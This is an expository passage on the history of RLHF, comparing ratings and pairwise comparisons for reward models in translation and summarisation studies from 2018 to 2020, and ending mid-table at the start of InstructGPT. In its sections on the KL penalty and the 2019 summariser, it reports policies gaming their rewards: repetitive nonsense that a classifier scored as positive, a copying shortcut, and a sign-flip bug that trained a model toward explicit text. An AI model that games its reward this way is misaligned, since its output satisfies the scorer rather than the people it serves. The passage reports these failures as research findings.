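A harsh rater might give three translations 1, 2 and 3, while a generous one gives the same translations 3, 4 and 5. Normalising turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1. Normalising the students' ratings raised agreement to 0.28, but comparisons have no equivalent correction.

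Individual raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Dropping inconsistent raters made a bigger difference and produced both figures that the 2020 paper on offline learning quotes: 0.51 for normalised ratings, from the eight most consistent raters, and 0.39 for comparisons, from the five most consistent. When the researchers instead dropped the translations that caused the most disagreement, comparisons came out slightly ahead, at 0.35 to 0.32. Which method looks more reliable depends on how the researchers clean the data.

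The students found comparing translations only slightly easier than rating them, scoring it 5.7 out of 10 for ease against 4.8, even though the choice of sentences should have favoured comparison. The researchers had picked pairs of similar length that differed as much as possible in their overlap with the reference, so one translation was usually clearly better. When rating, the students struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other and to score long sentences with one or two essential mistakes. They found comparison hard when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

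### Why a reward model beat direct training

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained one reward model to predict the normalised ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry rule. They tested both on 1,314 other translations by comparing the models' scores with translation edit rate, the number of edits needed to turn a translation into its reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons (ignoring the minus signs, since fewer edits are better).

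They then used the judgments to adapt a general translation system, which scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. For comparison, they repeated each experiment with judgments of the same translations simulated using reference translations.

| Method | BLEU with students' judgments | BLEU with simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
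| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |

Direct training can only make the 800 rated translations more or less probable, so the system soon fits those few examples and learns little about other sentences. A reward model learns what the better translations have in common, so it can score any translation the policy writes. Learning to judge translations is also simpler than learning to write them. In these experiments, the policy sampled five translations of each sentence and the reward model scored them all. Its scores were rough, but it could produce an unlimited number of them.

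To stop the reward models from memorising the students' few ratings, the researchers added 90,000 translations of other text, scored by BLEU, and drew about 80% of the training examples from these. They did not test a reward model trained on the BLEU scores alone, so some of the gain of 1.1 points may have come from those scores instead of the students' ratings. They also made the policy sample mostly translations to which it already gave a high probability, because the reward model's scores would have been less reliable for unusual ones.

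The students' judgments worked about as well as the simulated ones, which suggests that the main limit was the number of judgments rather than the noise in them. With unlimited simulated scores, the same system reached 32.5 BLEU. The students' feedback gave a much better result than eBay's, from about a hundredth as many translations. The students had a clear task, and their ratings could not be affected by annoyance with a product.

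### Crowd workers rate news summaries

Neither of these studies asked people to judge the trained systems, but Böhm, Gao and colleagues did in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), a paper on summarisation. They started from an existing dataset of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles with five summaries each, four written by automatic systems and one by a person. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each of the 2,500 summaries as −1, 0 or 1, and the researchers used the average.

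Many summarisation systems at the time trained on ROUGE scores. Böhm and colleagues found that the common versions of ROUGE had rank correlations of only 0.26 to 0.29 with the workers' ratings. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good met this definition. ROUGE is more reliable for ranking whole systems, where its errors average out over many articles, than for reinforcement learning, which rewards one summary at a time.

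Their reward model took the article and the summary as input, without a reference summary. BERT, a pretrained language model, turned both texts into lists of numbers, and a small network turned those into a score. On summaries held out from training, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.32 and 0.35 for two designs without BERT.

The fairest test of the reward used ExtAbsRL, a summariser that picks sentences from an article and then rephrases them. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The summaries averaged 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward and 2.20 with the learned reward, whose summaries won on 75% of the articles, against 15% for the ROUGE version. The ROUGE-1 score, which counts matching single words, fell from 40.9 to 39.2 with the learned reward. Part of the improvement in ratings came from less repetition, as six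 of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries were highly redundant, compared with two from the system trained on the learned reward.

In another test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles. NeuralTD, which builds summaries only from sentences in the article, averaged 2.52 with the learned reward, while two systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The systems differed in more than the reward, though. NeuralTD trained afresh on each article and received a hand-tuned bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences, which often summarise a news story well.

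The learned reward could not fix every fault. One ExtAbsRL summary said the boxer Mayweather had promised to be on time, but in the article Pacquiao made the promise. The reward trained only the part of the model that picks sentences and left the part that rephrases them unchanged.

Twenty or thirty articles make a small test. But these results do show people preferring the output of a system trained on human judgments.

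### Why the two studies disagree about comparisons

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler concluded that ratings were more useful than comparisons for estimating quality. Böhm and colleagues found a small difference in favour of comparisons. Their best reward model had a correlation of 0.505 when trained with the comparison loss and 0.487 when trained to predict ratings. The comparison loss also gave higher correlations with all five of their other network designs, by 0.01 to 0.06.

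The conflict is smaller than it seems, because nobody in the summary study compared summaries. The researchers derived the pairs from the ratings, counting the summary with the higher average as preferred, so they were testing two loss functions on the same set of ratings. In the translation study, the raters do not seem to be the reason comparisons did worse. When both kinds of judgment were simulated from the same BLEU scores, the correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, a slightly larger gap than with real people.

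The amount of data may explain part of it. If each input has N rated outputs, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. With two translations per sentence, the 800 ratings give 400 pairs. With five summaries per article, there are ten pairs per article, so the 2,500 ratings give up to 5,000 pairs. These pairs overlap, so they are not independent, but the model can still learn something about the order from each one.

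The encoder, the part of the network that reads the text, is a less convincing explanation, because the comparison loss also gave better results with the summary study's weaker encoders. Still, BERT was trained on far more text than the translation study's reward model, and a model trained on more text may need less information from each judgment.

The test measure is a stronger candidate. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and can shift by a different amount c(x) for each input x.

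Suppose two translations of an easy sentence deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and two translations of a hard sentence deserve 0.3 and 0.2. A model trained on comparisons might score the first pair 0.1 and 0.0 and the second pair 0.6 and 0.5. Each pair has the right order and the right gap, but the translations of the hard sentence rank above those of the easy one. The translation study ranked all its test translations in one list, which penalises this error. Böhm and colleagues mainly wanted to tell apart summaries of the same article, where the error makes no difference.

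The test measure and the number of pairs therefore probably both contribute, although the published results cannot separate their effects. In principle, the arbitrary c(x) should not affect the trained policy, since it cancels out of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. But Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used no such penalty, and subtracted a running average taken across sentences. Training could then reinforce every translation of a sentence with a large c(x), good or bad. This might explain some of the 0.3 BLEU difference between their two reward models.

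One remedy is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argued in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the mathematics allows this and that such comparisons can make better training data. It is unclear whether people can judge such pairs reliably.

### Later evidence on ratings and comparisons

Neither early study had ratings and comparisons from the same people, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) did. Its raters scored two chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on several qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data and tested how often they picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard set of 2,985 pairs.

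The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, almost the same as the 92.7 of the best model trained only on comparisons. But the comparison model relied on data about how strong each preference was. Its loss counted "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better", and without this weighting the model scored 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons did best, at 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment.

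Wang and colleagues also found that pairs derived from ratings, like those in the summary study, made comparatively poor training data for the Bradley-Terry loss. Ratings can hide preferences. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them. But Wang and colleagues warned that a score from a comparison-trained model is meaningful only relative to scores for other responses to the same prompt. This is the same c(x) problem as in the 2018 models, which were thousands of times smaller.

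Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that people agree more when they compare, but the size of the advantage varies a lot. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. Agreement about which translation was better, again on Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows:

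| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Simply choosing the better translation hardly improved agreement, although it cost about a third less than marking errors. The professionals' figures look much like the students' in 2018, but their task was harder because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Seeing two translations together helped most when the raters also marked errors. When both translations contained the same mistake, raters who saw one at a time often marked it in one and missed it in the other. For Chinese to English, raters marked such mistakes in the same place 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% of the time when they saw both side by side.

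The gap is clearer for pictures. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them. Agreement on the resulting rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. Ratings were needed to turn the rankings into scores. Two methods of calculating scores from the comparisons gave nearly the same results when the researchers fixed the scale with ratings that the experts agreed on, but the results diverged without those ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters judging how well captions fitted images were also faster and more consistent when comparing than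 when rating.

Raters can agree on which answer is better without saying how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only the winners of comparisons can always find the best model. Suppose model A gives the right dose of a medicine but writes a clumsy birthday poem, while model B gives the wrong dose but writes a good poem. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the dose and the other about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that sees only those comparisons must choose the same model for both, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

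To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Each answer took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In a small test where raters could also judge whole models, training on the amounts picked the model they preferred 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on winners alone. In full-scale training, the two methods matched held-out preferences about equally often, but training on amounts did better on the cases raters cared about most (56.7% against 52.8%, weighted by payment). Training on winners did better where the responses differed only in style. The payments were hypothetical and measured the strength of a preference between two responses, so the result does not show that 5-point ratings are better. Whitfill and Slocum also doubted that the steps on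 such scales are equal.

Developers generally make little use of these findings. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they usually train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data. Many ask raters how much better one response is, then reduce the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model. The large summarisation projects that followed these small studies, beginning with Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, relied instead on tens of thousands of comparisons.

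## Summarisation trained on tens of thousands of comparisons

OpenAI twice trained summarisers on large numbers of human comparisons. In 2019, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but the model was mostly copying sentences out of the text. A 2020 project used the same basic method with larger models and took far more care with its raters. Raters also preferred its summaries to human-written ones, and copying does not explain that result.

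### Style tasks and four-way choices

Ziegler and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. Raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read an input and picked the best of four outputs. Offering four outputs instead of two made better use of the time raters spent reading. The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing outputs. Also, when most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks by guessing.

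In the easier tasks, the model continued a short passage from a book with 24 tokens. Raters picked the happiest continuation or the most vividly descriptive one. After training on 5,000 choices, a majority of three raters preferred the model's continuation to the original GPT-2's on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description. In one passage, three visitors approach a police constable at a counter. The trained model had the constable wave them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

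Training on 20,000 human choices was no better than training on 5,000. The researchers also trained a model to score highly on a classifier of Amazon product reviews, which could score any text without human raters. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices over this one 77% of the time.

Fully optimising a reward may take more than 5,000 choices. In a separate test on a smaller model, the researchers had the review classifier make the choices, so they knew the true reward. Training needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's scores.

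### Where the KL penalty came from

A policy trained against the same classifier without a KL penalty answered every passage with nearly the same string of nonsense, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave this string a 99.97% chance of being positive.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work led by Natasha Jaques. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on existing melodies and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. The rules cover only part of what makes a melody pleasant, so the network also had to keep what it had learned from real music. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original network and maximised this quantity:

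average reward / c − KL divergence from the original network

Multiplying this by c gives the penalised objective of RLHF, with c in place of β. The researchers used the same method to design drug-like molecules.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The team collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and calculated rewards mostly from the people's reactions, such as cheerful wording, laughter and long conversations. The chatbot also earned a reward for asking questions. Without the penalty, it asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing sentences like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

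Crowd workers gave three versions with the penalty average quality ratings of 2.3 to 2.6 out of 7, and three versions without it 1.6 to 1.9. The penalty mainly stopped training from making the chatbots worse. The trained chatbots drew warmer reactions than the one they started from, but their quality ratings were no higher. Users could also vote replies up or down, but they did so too rarely for the votes to train a good chatbot. OpenAI avoided that shortage by paying for every judgment.

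### A summariser that copied

Ziegler and colleagues used two datasets for summarisation. CNN/DM contains news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the sites' highlights as reference summaries. TL;DR contains Reddit posts to which the posters added a short summary, usually marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The model took up to 500 tokens of input and generated up to 75.

The researchers expected a reward model trained only on GPT-2's first attempts to misjudge the different summaries the policy would write later, so they kept collecting choices during training. While the policy trained on two million summaries, raters judged its latest output, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the choices collected so far. After the initial batch, raters made three-quarters of the remaining choices in the first half of training.

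With 60,000 choices, the results against other summaries were as follows, again with a majority of three raters deciding each of 1,024 texts.

| Opponent | Trained model wins, TL;DR | Trained model wins, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human choices | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
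| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The result in the last row explains most of the other results. Lead-3, a program that copies the first three sentences of the text, beat the trained model on both datasets. The trained model had learned to do almost the same thing, copying 71% of its sentences on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DM word for word from the text.

The fine-tuned model was selective about which sentences it copied. Its summaries started with the first three words of the text for 28% of posts and 78% of articles. Those figures fell to 0.2% for posts that began with a greeting such as "hi" and 1.4% for articles with a colon in the first three words, as in "Winner:". But the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have learned little more than to favour copying.

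### Why raters rewarded copying

Copying from the source text was the most reliable way for this model to produce accurate summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each system for statements that the text did not support. The table combines their counts with the share of sentences that were new rather than copied, taken from OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

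| Training | New sentences, TL;DR | Accurate, TL;DR | New sentences, CNN/DM | Accurate, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond GPT-2 | 96% | 6 of 30 | 92% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 97% | 8 of 30 | 84% | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human choices | 94% | 11 of 30 | 70% | 20 of 30 |
| Human choices only | 29% | 26 of 30 | 2.5% | 29 of 30 |

When the supervised models paraphrased, they often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. The instructions told raters to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. When GPT-2 copied a sentence, the summary was likely to be accurate and raters were likely to prefer it, so training made copying more common. The raters' choices were partly reasonable, given their instructions and how badly the model paraphrased.

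Human-written references lost even though the researchers considered them accurate and better at capturing the main message. They suspected that raters were saving time by favouring copied sentences, which are easy to spot, whereas checking a paraphrase means reading the whole text carefully. OpenAI described this rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

Agreement rates offer some support for the idea that the raters shared a rule that the researchers did not. Two people picking the best of four summaries at random would agree 25% of the time. On TL;DR, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater only 38%, so raters agreed with each other more than with researchers. But the 38% figure has a standard error of five points, and the paper's main text gives it as 46%.

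Continuous collection made the problem harder to notice. Scale AI had to return answers within about 30 minutes. It checked its workers by mixing in questions on which several trusted workers had agreed, but a shortcut the trusted workers shared would have passed this check. The test questions used summaries from the original GPT-2, so workers could tell them apart from real questions more easily as the policy changed. By the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that worker's answers.

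The final evaluation could not reveal the problem either, because it used the same pool of raters and the same instructions as training. The 96% win rate over human writers was itself a warning sign. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of test "perilous" because a policy can learn the quirks of the people who judge it.

Some of the reference summaries were bad enough that they should have lost, though. Reddit users write them for fun, and the one for a long post about a musician reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

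### Continuous or batched collection

On the style tasks, collecting choices throughout training worked no better than collecting them all beforehand from the original GPT-2's outputs. On summaries, raters preferred the model trained with continuous collection to one trained on the same number of choices collected in advance, by 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on CNN/DM. Each figure compares single training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. On TL;DR, for example, the model trained on 60,000 choices won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000.

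The continuous system was also hard to build and debug, because a fault in data collection, the reward model or the policy stopped everything. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches. Raters judge a large batch of summaries, the reward model trains on their judgements, and the policy trains against the finished reward model. Raters then judge a new batch that includes the policy's summaries. The reward model still trains on recent output, but researchers have time to check the raters' answers before using them. According to the paper, an earlier dialogue study had found in simulation that the two approaches worked about equally well.

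An accident in the style experiments also showed the danger of leaving training unattended. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, in a way that kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as the worst possible output, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

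### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included most of the 2019 researchers, changed several things at once.

| Problem in 2019 | Change in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Fast turnaround left little time to check raters' answers | Large batches, with training in between |
| Raters and researchers judged quality differently | Training, hourly pay and direct contact for raters |
| Lead-3 was hard to beat on news | Training only on Reddit posts, with poor references filtered out |
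| A small model paraphrased inaccurately | Models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| The untrained starting model rarely summarised accurately | Supervised fine-tuning on references first |
| Learning to predict rewards disrupted the policy | A separate value network |

In PPO, the value network predicts the expected score, as the critic did in the translation experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. In the 2019 work it shared its parameters with the policy, so correcting a bad prediction also changed the weights used to generate text, which could undo some of the pretraining early on. The new team used a separate value network, initialised as a copy of the reward model. In a direct test, this led to clearly higher rewards than sharing parameters, although it needed more memory.

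Supervised fine-tuning alone would probably not have been enough. The 2019 project had also tried it, and the resulting model copied just 6% of its sentences on TL;DR. But only 11 of its 30 summaries were accurate, and raters preferred the copying model. A policy that starts by paraphrasing can keep doing so only if its paraphrases are good enough to win comparisons, which was more likely with a larger model.

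The researchers did not test batches against continuous collection, or attentive raters against hurried ones, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. They also said they had no systematic plan for choosing which summaries to compare. The dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons, and they trained four generations of reward model as it grew, on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. In about 44% of the final set, one of the two summaries was the reference. Fewer than a quarter included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

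### Training the raters

According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. Hourly pay removed the incentive to rush. New raters first judged a shared set of summaries. After some of these judgments, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards they could discuss hard cases in a chat room or on video calls. The team kept measuring how often each rater agreed with the researchers, and it dismissed the weakest raters.

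The raters' task also changed. Before seeing the post, they read each summary and wrote down what they understood from it, which exposed summaries that made sense only to someone who already knew the story. They then read the post and chose between two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The instructions gave the most weight to how well a summary represented the post as a whole and ranked accuracy lower.

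On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, when there were four options instead of two and chance agreement was 25% instead of 50%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 (0.46) as in 2019 (0.48). Agreement between raters and researchers rose from 0.17 (or 0.28, based on the 2019 paper's main text) to 0.54. Summaries were therefore about as hard to judge as before, but the raters now shared the researchers' idea of a good summary.

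The 77% figure covers only summaries from a single supervised model and excludes cases where either person had no preference. Across all the training data, the estimate was 73%. Combining the votes of three raters would have raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one rating per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Removing comparisons made with low confidence, or by raters who agreed less with the researchers, generally made the reward model worse. Dropping inconsistent raters had improved agreement in the students' translation ratings, but discarding data may help little when the raters have already been carefully selected.

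All this made the raters better at applying the researchers' standard, but it did not test whether that standard was right. The project aimed to produce the best possible summaries "according to our judgments". That is fairly harmless for Reddit posts, but the researchers warned that their judgments would often be the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

### Results on Reddit posts

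The team kept 123,169 Reddit posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. On posts held out from training, raters compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time, so in this test training on feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, the figure was about 70%.

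Length accounts for some of this. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, which cover more of the post, and the models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a model to the comparisons with this form:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + k log(length of A / length of B))

Here a and b measure the quality of the two systems, and k measures how much raters favour length. For summaries of equal length, the logarithm is zero and only a − b matters. With this correction, the larger model's win rate over the references fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

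Raters also scored individual summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall score to 45% of the summaries from the larger human-feedback model, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the references. Coverage of the important points improved most, but accuracy improved too. In one post, an employee forgets to tell one boss about the hours she works at another job, and so gets no shifts that week. The supervised model wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week", while the human-feedback model correctly wrote that she "was not scheduled this week".

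Copying no longer explains the raters' preference. The researchers measured copying by finding the longest series of word pairs that appeared in the same order in a summary and its post, allowing gaps, and dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. The figure was 46% for the larger human-feedback model and 49% for the supervised model it started from. Human feedback slightly raised the smaller model's figure, from 49% to 53%. The reward model also penalised the kind of error that had spoiled paraphrases in 2019. The larger reward model scored an original summary higher than a version with people's roles swapped about 97% of the time.

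The researchers trained reward models of several sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised the models' accuracy in predicting raters' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, increasing the data from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 improved accuracy by only a little over 3 points.

PPO may not have been essential. Best-of-N sampling from a supervised model produced summaries of similar quality when the average reward was the same. Optimising much further with either method can make summaries worse, because the reward model's scores eventually stop matching people's preferences.

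The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 32 graphics processors running for ten days. OpenAI argued that this was still cheaper than training a much larger model, because a small model trained on feedback could beat a much larger supervised one.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later reproduced the pattern with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, whereas neither OpenAI project had repeated its training runs for human evaluation. Quality rose with model size, and the two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the summaries, so the replication supports the training method more than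 the claims about human preference. The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, which helps explain why an open replication took so long.

### News articles without news training

The researchers then had the Reddit-trained models summarise CNN/DM articles without further training, and asked raters to score the summaries from 1 to 7. For comparison, they included T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters.

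| Source of summaries | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 1.3B, human feedback on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7B, pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

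The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback scored nearly as well on news as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. Imitating Reddit summaries left the model slightly worse on news than pretraining alone, although the pretrained model had example summaries in its prompt. Adding human feedback then raised its score by 0.84. The raters had judged only summaries of Reddit posts, so at least part of what the model learned from them applies to summaries in general.

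OpenAI went further in its blog post and said that the model's summaries rated higher than the references after allowing for length. This claim is less certain. Among the model's summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.87 higher. Extending that trend to the references' average length would give a score of about 6.5, higher than any in the table. But the references were 139 characters longer on average, while the standard deviation of the model's summary lengths was only 30, and nobody observed what the model would write at the references' length.

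Human judges again preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, even though they were much better supervised this time. The researchers suspected an error and reviewed 143 cases. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, usually because news sites write highlights for people who have already seen the headline. Ten contained facts that were not in the article. Adjusting for length reduced the opening's advantage, leaving scores of 5.68 for the opening and 5.54 for the reference.

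So the 2019 raters were probably right about news summaries more often than OpenAI had thought. The earlier failure is clearer on Reddit, where raters in 2019 preferred the first three sentences of a post to its reference summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying did poorly. Better raters are the most likely reason for the change, but the second project also filtered out bad reference summaries and allowed shorter summaries, which leave less room for copying.

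The reward models also generalised to news articles. Shown two summaries of an article, the larger model agreed with a rater 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two raters agreed with each other (66.9%). But choosing the longer summary matched raters 62.4% of the time, so these comparisons do little to distinguish a good method of judging summaries from a crude one. The model agreed with the combined vote of at least three raters 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for an individual rater, though the margins of error on both figures are six or seven points.

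*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) later tested the same transfer and found a similar ordering. It trained models on Reddit preferences and used GPT-4 to judge their summaries of CNN/DM articles. PPO had a win rate of 8.5% and DPO 6.0%, compared with 10.5% for a supervised model trained on news. The paper's own method, which is related to PPO but starts some of its training from partial summaries in the dataset, reached 12.0%. Preference training on Reddit posts can therefore come close to supervised training on news, and perhaps surpass it, but the usual methods do not reliably do so.

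### The missing comparison with demonstrations

The supervised models in the 2020 study learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and without pay. The models trained on feedback learned from these too, and then from thousands of hours of work by trained raters. Any advantage they had could therefore come from learning from comparisons, from the raters' care, or from both. A fairer test would have compared them with a supervised model trained on excellent summaries written by the same raters, paid for the same amount of time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not made this comparison and said that collecting the summaries was too expensive.

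Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) came closer to that test in *Balancing the Budget*. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, they fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. One of their four tasks was summarising Reddit posts, with the posters' own summaries as demonstrations and comparisons from the 2020 dataset. The models trained first on the demonstrations and then on the comparisons, mainly using DPO.

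With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best across the tasks. With more, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons worked best, usually with more comparisons than demonstrations. On summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. But without supervised training first, comparisons hardly improved the smaller models, and the larger ones needed a lot of data before their summaries got better. This supports the decision in 2020 to begin with supervised fine-tuning.

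The main analysis treated demonstrations and comparisons as equally expensive to collect. Writing a good summary probably takes longer than choosing between two, which would favour comparisons even more. But the demonstrations were summaries of uneven quality written by Reddit users, and better ones might have produced better models. The value of comparisons over equally careful demonstrations on this task is therefore still unmeasured.

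## From summaries to any instruction: the InstructGPT experiment

Stiennon and colleagues didn't need to collect demonstrations, because Reddit users had already summarised their own posts. No such demonstrations existed for the many kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. GPT-3 often failed even to attempt what a user asked. When a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, because it had learned to continue text and more exercises are a plausible continuation of the first.

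In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the summarisation procedure to this problem. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and named them InstructGPT. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, through which other companies' programs use its models.

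### The two procedures

| | Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reddit posts | Customers' prompts, plus some that raters wrote |
| Demonstrations | The posters' own summaries | Answers that raters wrote |
| Judgment | Choice between two summaries, with a degree of confidence | Ranking of four to nine outputs |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | 6 billion parameters for every policy |
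| Penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | KL penalty, β = 0.02 |
| Length of reinforcement learning | 1 million outputs | 256,000 outputs |
| Criteria for raters | Mainly how well the summary represents the post | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness |
| Main test | Win rate against the posters' summaries | Win rate against a 175-billion-parameter supervised model |

The three steps stayed the same: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, a reward model trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and PPO with a KL penalty. The researchers also worked closely with their raters in both projects. They added only some ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning, to limit declines in performance on other tasks.

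InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted raters' choices better, but training it was less stable, and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In early trials, 6-billion-parameter reward models had produced equally strong policies.

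### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on real instructions, but customers seldom gave GPT-3 any, and it did not reliably follow them. Customers more often typed the start of a text for the model to continue, such as a list of baby names that already included Alfred and Theo.

Raters therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. They made up some tasks and based others on uses that companies had described when applying for access to the API. They also wrote instructions with several worked examples, such as tweets labelled positive or negative. OpenAI trained a first model on the raters' answers and released it in early 2021. Because this model followed instructions, customers sent it prompts written as instructions, and OpenAI used these to train the later models.

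OpenAI took prompts only from its Playground, a web page where customers try out models by hand. It warned users there that it might train on what they typed. It limited each customer to about 200 prompts and removed near-duplicates that began with the same long passage. It kept some customers' prompts entirely for testing.

| Use in training | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | Total |
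|---|---|---|---|
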